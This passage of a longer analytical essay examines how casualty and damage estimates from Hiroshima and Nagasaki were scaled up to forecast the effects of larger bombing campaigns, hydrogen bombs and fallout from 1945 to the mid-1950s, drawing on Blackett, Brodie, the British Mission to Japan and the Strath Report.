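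On this estimate, an explosion then thought to equal 20,000 tons of TNT caused as much damage as about 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs. A forecaster who multiplied the damage per ton of ordinary bombs by 20,000 would have overestimated the damage almost tenfold, partly because a single large explosion damages a smaller area per ton than many small ones. The comparison is also uneven because incendiaries do most of their damage by setting the city on fire, and a figure in tons of TNT excludes the energy of burning houses.

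### Similar death tolls, different shares killed

By total deaths, the atomic bomb at Hiroshima looks like another very heavy raid. Dividing the deaths per square mile destroyed by the number of people living on each square mile gives a different result:

Hiroshima: 15,000 / 35,000 ≈ 43 per cent

Nagasaki: 20,000 / 65,000 ≈ 31 per cent

Tokyo: 5,300 / 130,000 ≈ 4 per cent

The Tokyo raid destroyed 3.4 times as much ground as the Hiroshima bomb, and the area it destroyed was 3.7 times as densely populated. But the share of people killed within the destroyed area was about 10 times as high in Hiroshima. These differences nearly cancel out, so the death tolls were close. A forecaster who knew the area the bomb would destroy and Hiroshima's population density, but assumed that 4 per cent would die as in Tokyo, would have predicted about 6,600 deaths.

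Part of the difference came from the lack of warning. An incendiary raid by hundreds of aircraft takes time, and its fires take time to spread, so many people can escape. In Hiroshima the authorities sounded the all-clear 45 minutes before the explosion, and people had stopped paying attention to small groups of aircraft. *The Effects of the Atomic Bombings* reports that many people were in the open and most of the rest were in flimsy houses or shops. A fuller report, the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima, Japan* (1947), also attributes the high death toll to empty shelters, the absence of an alert and the morning rush hour.

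Nagasaki had tunnel shelters for about 30 per cent of its population, but only about 400 people were in them when the bomb fell. The raid signal sounded seven minutes later. People inside the tunnels escaped injury unless they were exposed in the entrances. If the shelters had been full, and their occupants would otherwise have faced the average risk of dying, about 26,000 people might have died instead of 35,000 to 40,000. An earlier warning could therefore have substantially reduced the death toll from the same bomb.

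The explosion also killed or injured most of the people who might have helped. More than 90 per cent of Hiroshima's doctors were casualties, as were 1,654 of its 1,780 nurses, and only three of 45 civilian hospitals remained usable. Father Siemes, a priest who witnessed the aftermath, saw no organised rescue party for 30 hours. According to the British Mission to Japan, collapsing houses with heavy roof timbers and tiles caused the most deaths, and fires then burned many people trapped in the wreckage. In an ordinary raid, help can come from undamaged districts nearby. Anyone who applies a casualty rate from such raids to a later attack is assuming that rescue will work about as well.

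### How rough are the densities?

The Survey calculated the figure of 35,000 people per square mile from estimates that 245,000 people were in Hiroshima and that three fifths of them were in the central 4 square miles. Five rounds of evacuation had reduced the city's population from a wartime peak of 380,000. If 300,000 people had still been there, the density would have been 45,000 per square mile and the share killed 33 per cent.

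The number of deaths is uncertain too. The Manhattan Engineer District put it at 66,000, which would lower the share from 43 to about 40 per cent. The occupation authorities' official figures, 78,150 dead and 13,983 missing, would raise it to 56 per cent if all the missing had died. *Counting the dead at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2020) explains that the first American teams wanted general findings on "the effects of atomic bombs" for future planning. Any error in their count could therefore carry over into forecasts for other cities.

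The density used for Tokyo may be too high, because people had been leaving the city. If the true density was half that, the share killed there was 8 per cent. The atomic bomb still killed four times as large a share in Hiroshima, even using the lower figure of 33 per cent. These percentages are only rough comparisons, because they also count everyone who died as having been inside the destroyed area.

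*The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* uses the Survey's casualty rates from Japan to suggest what might happen in New York. It puts the daytime density of Manhattan at 145,000 people per square mile and calls the result "a grim conclusion". At a death rate of 43 per cent, about 62,000 people would die on each square mile destroyed. But that rate was observed mainly among people in wooden houses or in the open, and the calculation applies it to people in large steel and concrete buildings. It also assumes that the bomb would destroy as large an area in New York as it did in Japan. In Japan, well-built concrete buildings suffered structural damage only within a few hundred feet of the point below the explosion, although fire gutted many others.

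### Death rates by distance

The British Mission used a more careful method to predict deaths in another city. It needed to know what share of people had died at each distance from the explosion, but most city records were gone and the survivors had scattered. It found comparatively good records of where about 15,000 Hiroshima schoolchildren had been and what had happened to them. Most of the children had been working in groups around the city.

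The British Mission to Japan used these records to calculate the share of people killed in each of a series of rings. The third and fourth columns of the table below apply those shares to a city with the Mission's standard density of 45 people per acre, or 28,800 per square mile.

| Distance from centre of damage | Share killed | People in ring at standard density | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 – ¼ mile | 95% | 5,700 | 5,400 |
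| ¼ – ½ mile | 85% | 17,000 | 14,400 |
| ½ – ¾ mile | 58% | 28,300 | 16,400 |
| ¾ – 1 mile | 35% | 39,600 | 13,900 |
| 1 – 1½ miles | 13% | 113,100 | 14,700 |
| 1½ – 2 miles | 0.5% | 158,300 | 800 |

The deaths add up to about 65,500, close to the Mission's figure of 65,000. The ring between 1 and 1½ miles from the centre had a much lower death rate than the ring between a quarter and half a mile, but slightly more deaths, because it contained nearly seven times as many people. Small errors in the death rates far from the centre therefore affect the total more than they might seem to.

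The Mission tested the table on Nagasaki, where rather fewer than 100,000 people had been exposed in the Urakami valley. According to its preliminary report, which had reached the Strategic Bombing Survey by the end of January 1946, the Mission took population figures for 24 groups of neighbourhood associations and distributed the people among rings 1,000 feet wide. The table then predicted 37,000 deaths. The Mission had separately estimated 34,000 from population records, and the medical authorities were using a figure of 40,000. Once the Mission knew where people had been, death rates from one city therefore predicted the number of deaths in another to within about 10 per cent.

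Another comparison supports the schoolchildren's death rates. The area destroyed in Hiroshima, 4.7 square miles, equals a circle with a radius of about 1.2 miles. If people were spread evenly across that circle, the schoolchildren's rates would give an average death rate of about 41 per cent, close to the 43 per cent calculated from the Survey's totals.

The Mission's final report regarded the children as a representative mixture of people indoors and outdoors, but they may not have been. *The Effects of the Atomic Bombings* reports that nearly all Hiroshima's schoolchildren were working outdoors, helping to clear buildings for firebreaks. The preliminary report of the British Mission to Japan also suggested that a disproportionate number of the children may have been outdoors. If so, the table overstates the danger to people in buildings, which is consistent with the slightly high prediction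 for Nagasaki.

To apply the result to Britain, the Mission allowed for stronger houses, a lower risk of fire and better rescue services. It could only guess their effect, but thought they were unlikely to reduce deaths by more than a quarter. It therefore estimated that one bomb would kill about 50,000 people, compared with the 60,000 killed by all air attacks on Britain during the war. The Mission called the 50,000 estimate probably the most important figure in its report. Its method applied the Japanese death rates at each distance from the explosion to a British population density, then made a separate allowance for buildings and rescue, which later planners can correct without changing the rest.

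### Why 50,000 and not 11,000?

The Mission's corresponding figure for a German V2 rocket was 15 deaths. Counting the V2's warhead as one ton of TNT and the atomic bomb as 20,000 gives two simple forecasts. A fixed rate of deaths per ton predicts 300,000 deaths from the atomic bomb. The cube-root rule for blast, which makes the affected area grow with the two-thirds power of yield, predicts about 11,000:

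20,000^(2/3) ≈ 740, and 15 × 740 ≈ 11,000

The Mission's estimate implies that the atomic bomb would kill about 3,300 times as many people as a V2. That is one sixth of the ratio of their yields but 4.5 times the ratio of their blast areas.

Some of this gap comes from where each weapon exploded. A V2 exploded when it hit the ground, so part of its energy went into making a crater, and the nearest buildings shielded those behind them. It also wasted much of its force on a small area that a weaker blast would have destroyed. The atomic bombs exploded roughly 1,750 to 2,000 feet up and spread their pressure over a wide area. Within about 18 feet, even a 100-pound bomb exploding on the ground produced a higher pressure than the atomic bombs did anywhere in the two cities.

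The atomic blast also lasted longer than a small bomb's, so it brought down walls at lower pressures. The Survey's figures for brick buildings show the combined effect. A one-ton bomb bursting at ground level caused structural damage out to about 110 feet. The cube-root rule would extend that to about 3,000 feet for 20,000 tons, but the Nagasaki bomb caused similar damage out to an average of 6,000 feet. On this evidence, the atomic bomb damaged four times the area the rule predicts and almost 3,000 times the area damaged by the one-ton bomb, which is close to the ratio of deaths.

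Projecting the trend among ordinary bombs would have overestimated the atomic bomb's damage radius. In the Survey's figures, a hypothetical 10-ton bomb weighs 40 times as much as a 500-pound bomb and damages brick buildings out to about seven times the distance, so the radius grows slightly faster than the square root of the weight. Even growth at the square root, extended from one ton to 20,000 tons, would give a radius of about 15,500 feet, more than two and a half times the atomic bomb's actual radius.

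The Mission had the opposite problem when it estimated yield from damage. In its preliminary report, it used pressures measured around test charges to estimate that the atomic explosions were equivalent to at least 3,000 tons of TNT and possibly as much as 10,000. The atomic bombs appeared to do less blast damage than 20,000 tons should have done when the estimate was scaled up from the test charges, but more when it was scaled up from ordinary bombs. Forecasts made this way in 1945 therefore depended heavily on which smaller explosion the forecaster started from.

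Heat and radiation also caused deaths that a rule based on blast leaves out. The Mission thought that debris and burns had each killed about half of those who died immediately, though many people had more than one fatal injury. If burns had killed nobody, the ratio of deaths would therefore have fallen by at most about half, to between 1,700 and 3,300. Lack of warning explains little of the gap, because a V2 fell faster than sound and its victims had no warning either. The evidence does not show exactly how much burst height, blast duration, fire, radiation and failed rescue each contributed, but together they are more than enough to explain a factor of 4.5.

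### Choosing what to measure

The atomic bomb was either a sudden break or a modest change, depending on what is counted. The table compares Hiroshima with the Tokyo raid, using 75,000 deaths for Hiroshima and counting only aircraft that dropped bombs.

| Measure | Hiroshima | Tokyo | Hiroshima as a multiple of Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 75,000 | 83,600 | 0.9 |
| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 15.8 | 0.3 |
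| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 5,300 | 3 |
| Share killed in destroyed area | 43% | 4% | 10 |
| Deaths per aircraft | 75,000 | 300 | 250 |

The bomb would look even weaker if judged by industrial damage. The explosion and fire destroyed 62,000 of Hiroshima's 90,000 buildings, but the large factories stood on the outskirts. *The Effects of the Atomic Bombings* estimates that plants that accounted for nearly three quarters of the city's industrial production could have resumed normal work within 30 days if the war had continued.

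AI Impacts found a similar split: energy per kilogram jumped by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress, while the cost per ton of TNT equivalent showed no clear improvement. It attributed the jump to the gap between chemical and nuclear energies, not directly to the chain reaction. It also found that the large improvement in cost came after 1945. A recent American plan for 3,000 weapons implied about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with $16,800 for building one more early bomb, although some of the later weapons may have been refurbished.

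Cost per ton of TNT equivalent is a poor measure of cost per unit of damage. AI Impacts put the price of building one more early bomb at about $335 million in 2014 dollars. If that bomb did as much damage as 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, each ton it replaced cost about $160,000, around 15 times the price of a ton of TNT. But this comparison leaves out bomb casings, fuel, crews and the other 209 aircraft that an ordinary attack would have needed, and including them could reverse the result.

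One objection to such choices is that an analyst can make almost any discontinuity disappear by finding a measure that changes smoothly. On this view, what mattered about the atomic bomb was that physics allowed an explosive with roughly a million times as much energy per kilogram as any chemical one. Someone in the early twentieth century could have seen this by studying atomic masses, but not by extrapolating from the history of chemical explosives. Analysts turned to cost per unit of energy only after the bomb had appeared.

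The objection is strong for estimates of what a weapon could do, but weaker for forecasts of realised harm. No one could have predicted from energy per kilogram that 20,000 tons of TNT equivalent would have the same effect as 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, or that deaths in Hiroshima would be close to those in Tokyo. A forecaster can avoid some of the difficulty by choosing a measure beforehand that suits the decision. A civil defence planner needs to know how many people could die if one aircraft gets through, and by that measure the change in 1945 was abrupt.

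### Wilson's ranking of the raids

The writer Ward Wilson made the best-known argument that Hiroshima was not exceptional. In a talk published as the Carnegie Council's *Five Myths About Nuclear Weapons* (2013), he compared the 68 Japanese cities that the United States bombed in the summer of 1945. He ranked Hiroshima second in deaths (behind Tokyo), sixth in area destroyed and seventeenth in the percentage of the city destroyed. He reasoned that if Japanese leaders had already seen raids this destructive, one more need not have shocked them into surrender.

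The ranking is more informative about what Japan had already endured than about the bomb. The share of a city destroyed depends on the city's size and boundaries, and the area destroyed doesn't show how many people lived there. Hiroshima came second in deaths even though evacuation had reduced its population by more than a third from its peak. The list also compares attacks by hundreds of aircraft with an attack by one. The Tokyo raid that killed more people than the Hiroshima bombing took place in March, so Hiroshima would probably come first in deaths on a list limited to the summer.

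In *The Winning Weapon?*, Wilson (2007) concluded from Japanese, Soviet and American archives that the bombing of Hiroshima had played virtually no part in Japan's surrender. He compared how senior Japanese officials reacted to the bomb and to the Soviet invasion of 9 August, and found that only the invasion caused a crisis. He argued that Japanese leaders later blamed the bomb because losing to a miraculous weapon was less embarrassing. When Wilson (2013) repeated this argument in *Rethinking Nuclear Weapons*, an audience member replied that the Soviet Union had declared war because of Hiroshima. If so, the bomb could have hastened the surrender indirectly, even if Japanese leaders reacted more strongly to the invasion.

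Other critics have focused on Wilson's conclusions about deterrence, the use of threats to prevent an attack. Culp, in *A Critical Examination of "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence"*, challenged an article Wilson had published in 2008, and the two continued the debate in the same journal. *Nuclear Myth-Busting*, another reply to Wilson, accepts that destroying cities has not been an effective way to win wars, and that historians increasingly give the Soviet declaration of war more weight than the bomb in explaining Japan's surrender. But it argues that Wilson should have asked whether the threat of destruction has prevented or ended wars. A government deciding whether to risk a war has to consider what an enemy's bombs could do to its cities. The ranking of past raids is a poor guide to this because it does not show how many more such attacks the enemy could make.

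## Forecasts of nuclear war from 1945 to 1955

Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and estimates of how many it would need to defeat the Soviet Union ranged from fifty to several thousand. Forecasters broadly agreed on what one bomb had done to Hiroshima, but disagreed about which earlier case to use to predict what many bombs would do to a country.

The figure of fifty bombs came from William Laurence, who covered atomic energy for The New York Times. Volta Torrey, a journalist who had helped write the US Strategic Bombing Survey, described Laurence's method in *Letter on Blackett's Book* (1949). Laurence counted forty cities with more than 200,000 people, allotted one bomb to each, and added ten more for the larger cities and the oil fields of the Caucasus.

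### Blackett's estimate

The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, a pioneer of operational research (the scientific study of military operations), started from the bombing of Germany. He preferred it to Hiroshima and Nagasaki as evidence because the long campaign gave him a larger sample, which he thought more reliable. His first book on the subject appeared in Britain in 1948 as *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* and in the United States in 1949 as *Fear, War, and the Bomb* (Blackett, 1962, *Studies of War*, preface).

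He noted that German war production kept rising under heavy bombing until the summer of 1944. It then fell quickly, mainly because oil was short and air attacks on transport had held up coal and food. He gave little weight to destroyed factories or civilian demoralisation. He thought Germany lost the war because of its losses in land battles, above all on the Eastern Front, and that 1.3 million tons of bombs had not decided the outcome.

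Blackett then converted the tonnage into atomic bombs. He assumed that about 400 "improved" ones would cause the same material destruction:

1,300,000 tons / 400 bombs = 3,250 tons per bomb

According to a review by the physicist William Fowler, Fowler (1949), in *P.M.S. Blackett*, the book treated one atomic bomb as the equal of 2,000 tons of ordinary explosive, close to the Survey's 2,100 tons for Hiroshima. At that rate, matching the German campaign would take 650 bombs. The word "improved" probably explains the difference. If damage grows with the two-thirds power of yield, a bomb worth 3,250 tons needs about twice the yield of one worth 2,000:

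(3,250 / 2,000)^(3/2) ≈ 2.1

That is a bomb equivalent to roughly 40,000 tons of TNT. *Time* reported that an American general had hinted at a bomb of exactly this size in a talk to a conference of mayors.

Blackett's last step was to extend the estimate from Germany to the Soviet Union. He assumed that the number of bombs needed would rise with the area and population of the country attacked, and concluded that it would "run into thousands". This step is much less well supported than the one before it. In 1939 the Soviet Union had a little over twice Germany's population and roughly forty times its area, so scaling 400 bombs by population gives about 900, and scaling by area gives about 16,000. Blackett's answer lies within that range, but the German evidence doesn't show where in the range it should lie.

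### Objections to the German comparison

Torrey accepted the production figures but not the conclusion. Some of the people who worked on the Survey had been as surprised by the figures as Blackett was, yet its report on Europe ended by calling Allied air power decisive. Torrey's best evidence was Germany's fuel shortage. Until May 1944, the Allies did not attack the plants that made nearly all of Germany's aviation gasoline. The German air force used 195,000 tons that month and 41,000 tons in November. On the Eastern Front, the Germans massed 1,200 tanks to hold the Baranov bridgehead and lost them when they ran out of fuel.

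Lord Cherwell, Churchill's wartime scientific adviser, also attacked the German evidence. *The Atomic Bomb in War* (Levin Chronicle, 1948), a New Zealand newspaper report, summarises his article in the Daily Telegraph. Cherwell complained that Blackett's charts left out the final year of the war, when the Allies dropped two thirds of their bombs. He added that the rise in German aircraft production meant less than it seemed to, because bombing had forced Germany to switch from bombers to fighters, which took a fifth as many hours of work to build. Cherwell was also defending his own record, as he and Blackett had disagreed in 1942 about how much German housing the RAF could destroy.

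The charts may have been incomplete, but Blackett did discuss the collapse that began in August 1944. His account is weak because he attributed the collapse to the loss of transport and oil, which bombing had largely caused, and then denied that bombing had directly caused the defeat. The forecast depends on whether bombing decided the war. If 1.3 million tons of bombs failed to do so, 400 atomic bombs would have been too few against Germany, but if the Survey was right, 400 would have been more than enough, since the Allies had dropped much of that tonnage before they found the most damaging targets.

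Torrey also questioned whether a larger country would require more bombs. He wrote that an elephant is far bigger than a mouse but has only one brain and one heart. Ten plants had made 80 per cent of Germany's aviation gasoline, and one group of plants at Schweinfurt had made 52 per cent of its anti-friction bearings. If Soviet industry was concentrated in the same way, the number of vital targets would not grow with the size of the country.

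That argument depends on knowing where the vital plants are. Torrey conceded that the German data might not apply to the Soviet Union. Hessler, a former naval officer, pointed out in the magazine article *The A-Bomb Won't Do What You Think!* (1949) that Soviet industry had been moving east and that the locations of many plants were secret. The Allies had taken years to settle on oil and transport as targets in Germany, a country they knew far better.

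### Fifty, 400 or 6,500

Hessler cited two more estimates, from the physicist Philip Morrison and the bombing analyst Stefan Possony. Comparing them with the others shows that the forecasters were counting bombs for different purposes.

| Forecaster | Bombs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Laurence | 50 | Hit 40 cities and the Caucasus oil fields |
| Blackett | about 400 | Match the material damage to Germany |
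| Morrison | at least 1,000 | Match the damage from the German campaign at Stalingrad |
| Blackett | thousands | Decide a war with the Soviet Union |
| Possony | about 6,500 | Destroy all the cities of a major enemy |

For his total, Laurence also assumed that nearly every bomb would reach its target and that one would be enough for most cities. Hessler doubted that one was enough. Trains could run through Hiroshima again within 48 hours, and he thought it would have taken several bombs to destroy the whole city, including its outlying factories. Blackett's method, by contrast, overstated the number of bombs needed, because many of the 1.3 million tons had missed, and an atomic bomb can miss by much more than an ordinary bomb and still destroy its target. If atomic bombers aimed no worse than the wartime crews had, fewer than 400 bombs would have done the same damage.

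The Spectator's *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), a review of Blackett's book, blamed the word "decisive" for much of the confusion. The reviewer agreed that a few bombs would not end a war against a strong country. But he argued that if Germany had had two or three, it might have stopped the Allies from landing in Normandy, because the invasion depended on unloading supplies in one small area. This mattered for arms control, because inspectors could safely miss a few bombs only if it took hundreds to affect a war.

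### Equal damage, unequal deaths

Blackett's 400 bombs would have matched the bombing of Germany in material damage but killed many more people. *Are Nuclear Weapons 100 times Less Effective Than Supposed*, an article on the technology website NextBigFuture, quotes a secret British Home Office report of 1950, which estimated that repeating the damage to Germany would have taken over 300 atomic bombs, plus 500,000 tons of ordinary bombs for targets too small to justify an atomic one. By its estimate, repeating the 300,000 civilian deaths would have taken about 80 atomic bombs dropped with late-war accuracy, or about 20 placed accurately on the centres of large cities.

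The damage estimate is close to Blackett's. If 300 bombs replaced the other 800,000 tons, each replaced about 2,700 tons. The estimate of deaths implies 3,750 people per bomb at wartime accuracy and 15,000 with accurate aim, both far below the 50,000 that the British Mission to Japan had forecast for a British city. At 3,750 deaths each, Blackett's 400 bombs would still have killed 1.5 million people, five times as many as the bombing they were supposed to equal.

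Comparing weapons by deaths can also overstate the power of the newer weapon. Hessler described a common calculation that multiplied the 300 bombers used against Tokyo in March 1945 by four, because Tokyo was about four times as crowded as Hiroshima, and so equated one atomic bomb with 1,200 loaded bombers. The calculation assumed that a future city would be as unprepared as Hiroshima. Hessler objected that with a warning, Hiroshima's losses might have been much less than half as great.

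### Two days of routine bombing

Soon after the war, some officers of the US Army Air Forces tried to play down the atomic bomb by telling the press that two days of routine conventional bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, answered them in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a book he edited. His argument circulated as a draft in February 1946.

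Brodie accepted the officers' comparison, which counted the aircraft needed to do the same damage. He thought the job would have taken 500 or more bombers, more than double the Survey's later figure of 210, and he allowed for the cube-root rule. He replied by comparing the damage that the same number of aircraft could do with atomic bombs. If each of those 500 bombers carried one, they could destroy 500 cities like Hiroshima in the same two days.

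In the chapter *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) argued that ordinary bombs could destroy a city as effectively as atomic bombs, and that the main change was that atomic bombs would "concentrate the violence in terms of time". Bombing had previously depended on the cumulative effect of many raids, which gave the defender time to shoot down aircraft, warn people and repair damage.

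Air defence had worked by attrition. Brodie's rule of thumb was that about 90 per cent of the bombers had to come back from each raid, or the attacker would run out of aircraft before the enemy gave in. An air force that loses 10 per cent on every raid and cannot replace them has about a third of its bombers left after ten:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

An attacker with atomic bombs may need only one raid, and a defence that stops 10 per cent of the bombers achieves almost nothing. Crews might not have to return, so existing bombers could reach targets at more than twice their usual range.

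Even a much better defence might fail against atomic bombs. On 28 August 1944 the British shot down 97 of the 101 German flying bombs that approached the country, and the other four reached London. Brodie observed that nobody in London would have thought this a good result if those four had been atomic. If they had fallen on separate districts and each had killed 50,000 people, as the British Mission estimated for one bomb, the total would have been 200,000 deaths, more than three times the number of civilians killed by all the air attacks on Britain during the war.

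London withstood about 2,300 flying bombs in eighty days because each did limited damage and the city kept its essential services going. Much depends on the pace of destruction. Suppose raids destroy 5 per cent of a country's factories every month and repairs restore 4 per cent. After twenty months, the raids have destroyed the equivalent of every factory, but the country has lost only 20 per cent of its capacity. If the same total damage comes in one day, the country loses all its factories and the workshops needed to repair them.

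Brodie also expected more deaths for the same physical damage, because a few aircraft flying very high would give residents little time to take shelter. Hessler was more hopeful about warnings, but residents who took shelter from every small group of aircraft would spend much of the war underground.

Cherwell similarly complained that Blackett had dismissed the difference between damage spread over years and destruction all over a country at once. Blackett could have replied that in 1948 nobody had enough bombs to cause such widespread destruction at once.

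### Which premises needed small, scarce bombs?

Figures that the US government later declassified show that it had only 9 atomic bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948. The 400 in Blackett's calculation was therefore eight times the American stockpile when his book appeared, and Laurence's 50 would have used all of it. With so few bombs, the country would have had to continue an attack as it produced more, and such a slow campaign would have resembled the bombing of Germany. It was therefore more reasonable for Blackett to neglect the pace of an attack in 1948 than it would have been later.

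The argument that a quick victory would take thousands of bombs soon stopped being reasonable, because the American stockpile passed 2,400 in 1955. Brodie had foreseen this growth in 1946, when he wrote that 5,000 bombs was not an impossible figure for a great power after ten or fifteen years of production. The United States passed that number in 1957. In his example, a country with 5,000 bombs could waste nine of every ten and still land 500 on enemy cities. He supported the forecast with the cost of bombs and the supply of uranium, neither of which he could have learned from the history of bombing.

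Blackett's estimate that one atomic bomb equaled 2,000 to 3,250 tons of ordinary bombs depended on yield. He had allowed for bombs about twice as powerful as Hiroshima's, but Time's article suggested that a bomb 50 times as powerful as the 40,000-ton model, or 2 million tons, could be built without any new principle. Under the two-thirds rule, such a bomb would do as much damage as about 43,000 tons of ordinary bombs, and 30 of them would match the whole bombing campaign against Germany.

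Other parts of his case did not depend on bombs being small or scarce. German production did rise until the summer of 1944, and destroying a city's houses did not always stop its factories. His belief that wars between large countries are won on land depends more on the size of the arsenal, because an army needs fuel and ammunition, and a large enough attack would cut off both.

### The hydrogen bomb

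The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. In October the US Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, considered whether the United States should hurry to develop a hydrogen bomb. Atomic bombs release energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and adding more fuel makes it more powerful.

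The idea of a hydrogen bomb had seemed unreal even to people who took the atomic bomb seriously. In *The Hell Bomb*, Laurence recalled that he was inclined to disbelieve it when he first heard about it at Los Alamos, before the first atomic bomb test.

In its report of 30 October 1949, the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission saw no limit to the explosive power of a hydrogen bomb except the difficulty of delivering it. The members expected the bomb to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs, damage an area of hundreds of square miles, and cause serious radioactive contamination. They advised against a crash programme to develop it, and most of them warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead with development.

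The committee had no hydrogen bomb to observe, but its figures for power and area agree with the scaling law for blast. A bomb of 10 million tons, or 10 megatons, has 500 times the yield then attributed to the Hiroshima bomb, which destroyed 4.7 square miles:

500^(2/3) ≈ 63, and 4.7 × 63 ≈ 300 square miles

The first full-scale American test of the principle, in November 1952, yielded about 10 megatons.

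The same rule changes the result of Blackett's calculation. If the Hiroshima bomb was worth 2,000 tons of ordinary bombs, a 10-megaton bomb is worth about 126,000, and ten of them would match the 1.3 million tons dropped on Germany. This comparison overstates the damage from the larger bomb, because few cities cover 300 square miles and much of the blast would fall on open country. Still, a forecaster who changed only the size of the bomb in Blackett's reasoning would have estimated that war with the Soviet Union required dozens or hundreds of hydrogen bombs, rather than thousands of atomic ones.

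### Castle Bravo and fallout

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. They had counted on one form of lithium in the fuel, lithium-6, to produce tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They treated the rest, lithium-7, as almost inert, but at the energies inside the bomb it also produced tritium, which made the explosion more powerful than planned.

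This mistake had a moderate effect on the blast forecast, since under the two-thirds rule 15 megatons affects an area about 1.8 times as large as 6 megatons does. The fallout, radioactive material that came down hours later and far from the explosion, was a much more serious surprise. It landed on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and American ships removed the islanders only after two to three days. Many people from Rongelap suffered skin burns and lost hair. All 23 crew members of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat that had been outside the announced danger zone, fell ill with radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September.

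In February 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission announced that about 7,000 square miles had been so contaminated that people there might have had to leave or take shelter to survive. Scaling up the area destroyed at Hiroshima to 15 megatons gives about 390 square miles. The two areas involve different dangers, but a forecast based only on blast would have missed a lethal zone about 18 times as large as the one it predicted.

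Reliable information reached the public slowly. Harold Shapiro's essay on the test, *Experiment in Annihilation* (Laurents, 1954), appeared late that year under a pen name because he feared the anti-communist investigations of the time. His son, the physicist Max Tegmark, later described it as the first comprehensive unclassified paper on the hydrogen bomb and the problems of its early testing.

Forecasters could not have learned from Hiroshima and Nagasaki how much fallout to expect. Both bombs exploded too high for their fireballs to touch the ground. Most of the radioactive material rose as very fine particles, which spread widely and lost much of their radioactivity before coming down, although rain brought some down near the cities. When a bomb explodes on the ground, the fireball draws up soil or, at Bikini, coral. Radioactive material sticks to the larger grains, which fall downwind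 within hours. Castle Bravo also split far more heavy atoms than the 1945 bombs, so it produced far more radioactive material.

The radiation deaths in Japan came almost entirely from rays released at the moment of the explosion. Hessler generalised from this in 1949, writing that lasting radioactivity was unlikely to matter except after an underwater explosion, and that people could usually enter the devastated area without danger. This was broadly true of high bursts, which he thought armed forces would choose. He had no basis for applying it to hydrogen bombs exploded on the ground.

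The US Survey cautioned in 1946 that a bomb exploding on the ground might have different effects. Cherwell objected more forcefully in 1948 that Blackett had relied entirely on bombs exploding a quarter of a mile up and had never considered radioactive dust from a ground burst, which might keep repair crews away for months. Neither the Survey nor Cherwell estimated how large an area the dust could make dangerous.

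Forecasters had better evidence about radioactive contamination than Hiroshima provided. The first atomic test, on a tower about 100 feet high in New Mexico in July 1945, produced fallout that burned cattle grazing miles away. An underwater test at Bikini in 1946 left ships too radioactive for crews to clean. Both tests were closer to ground bursts than the attacks on Japan were, but casualty forecasts continued to start from the figures those attacks had supplied.

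### Ten bombs on Britain

The British government asked a small group under William Strath, a senior civil servant, to work out what hydrogen bombs would do to the country. The Strath Report, finished in March 1955 and kept secret for decades, considered a night attack on the main cities with ten bombs of 10 megatons each. The group estimated that if Britain had made no preparations, the attack would kill about 12 million people and seriously injure another 4 million, together nearly a third of the population.

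Blast and heat accounted for more than 9 million of the deaths, or over 900,000 per bomb, about 18 times the British Mission's estimate for an atomic bomb. Under the rule for blast, the toll would have been 63 times the Mission's estimate, or more than 3 million deaths per bomb. Most of the gap is probably due to the size of cities. The Mission assumed a crowded district extending out to two miles from the explosion. For 10 megatons, the same calculation requires equally crowded streets out to almost sixteen miles, and no British city was that large.

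Extrapolating from Hiroshima by blast alone would thus have overestimated deaths from blast and left out deaths from radiation. In the Strath estimate, radiation caused nearly 3 million deaths, around five times the total forecast in 1937 for sixty days of bombing with high explosive. These people would not necessarily have lived in the cities attacked, because fallout could also reach the countryside, where pre-war planners had sent children to escape the bombs.

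By Blackett's method, ten such bombs would also do roughly as much material damage as all the bombs the Allies had dropped on Germany. The Home Office put German civilian deaths from that campaign at 300,000, and Strath's group expected 40 times as many in Britain. This compares recorded deaths in one country with a forecast for another, but it shows that material damage is a poor guide to deaths.

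The assumption that Britain had made no preparations mattered more for fallout than for blast. Brodie had argued that atomic bombs deprived cities of the time to protect themselves, and hydrogen bombs left even less time close to the explosion. People farther downwind might have some hours before the fallout arrived, and its radioactivity then weakens quickly. The dose rate falls to roughly a tenth with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after 49 hours it is about one hundredth of what it was after one hour. Someone who knew that fallout was coming, reached a thick-walled cellar in time and stayed there for two days would avoid much of the dose.

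## Fire, smoke and climate in estimates of nuclear war

Hiroshima is the main precedent for estimating how many people a hydrogen bomb would kill, but two ways of scaling it up give death tolls that differ by up to a factor of four. At Hiroshima, blast and fire damaged nearly the same area. The fire reached about 2 kilometres from the centre, and blast injuries and burns became rarer with distance at about the same rate, so it is unclear from the records which of the two determined the death rate. With a larger bomb, blast and fire reach different distances. Smoke from the fires raises a further problem, because it could cause famine in countries where no bomb fell.

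### Blast pressure or burned area

The standard American method estimates death rates from peak overpressure, the amount by which the blast wave raises the air pressure above normal. The physicist Theodore Postol explains and criticises this method in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (1986). He gives the example of a place 1.5 kilometres from the centre of Hiroshima, where the overpressure was about 5 pounds per square inch (psi) and about 30 per cent of people died. A one-megaton bomb produces 5 psi at about 6.5 kilometres, so the method assumes that 30 per cent of people would die there too.

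This is the cube-root rule for blast. Heat follows a different rule, because it radiates outward through the surface of an ever larger sphere. In clear air, the heat Q that reaches each unit of area depends on the yield W and the distance R:

Q ∝ W / R²

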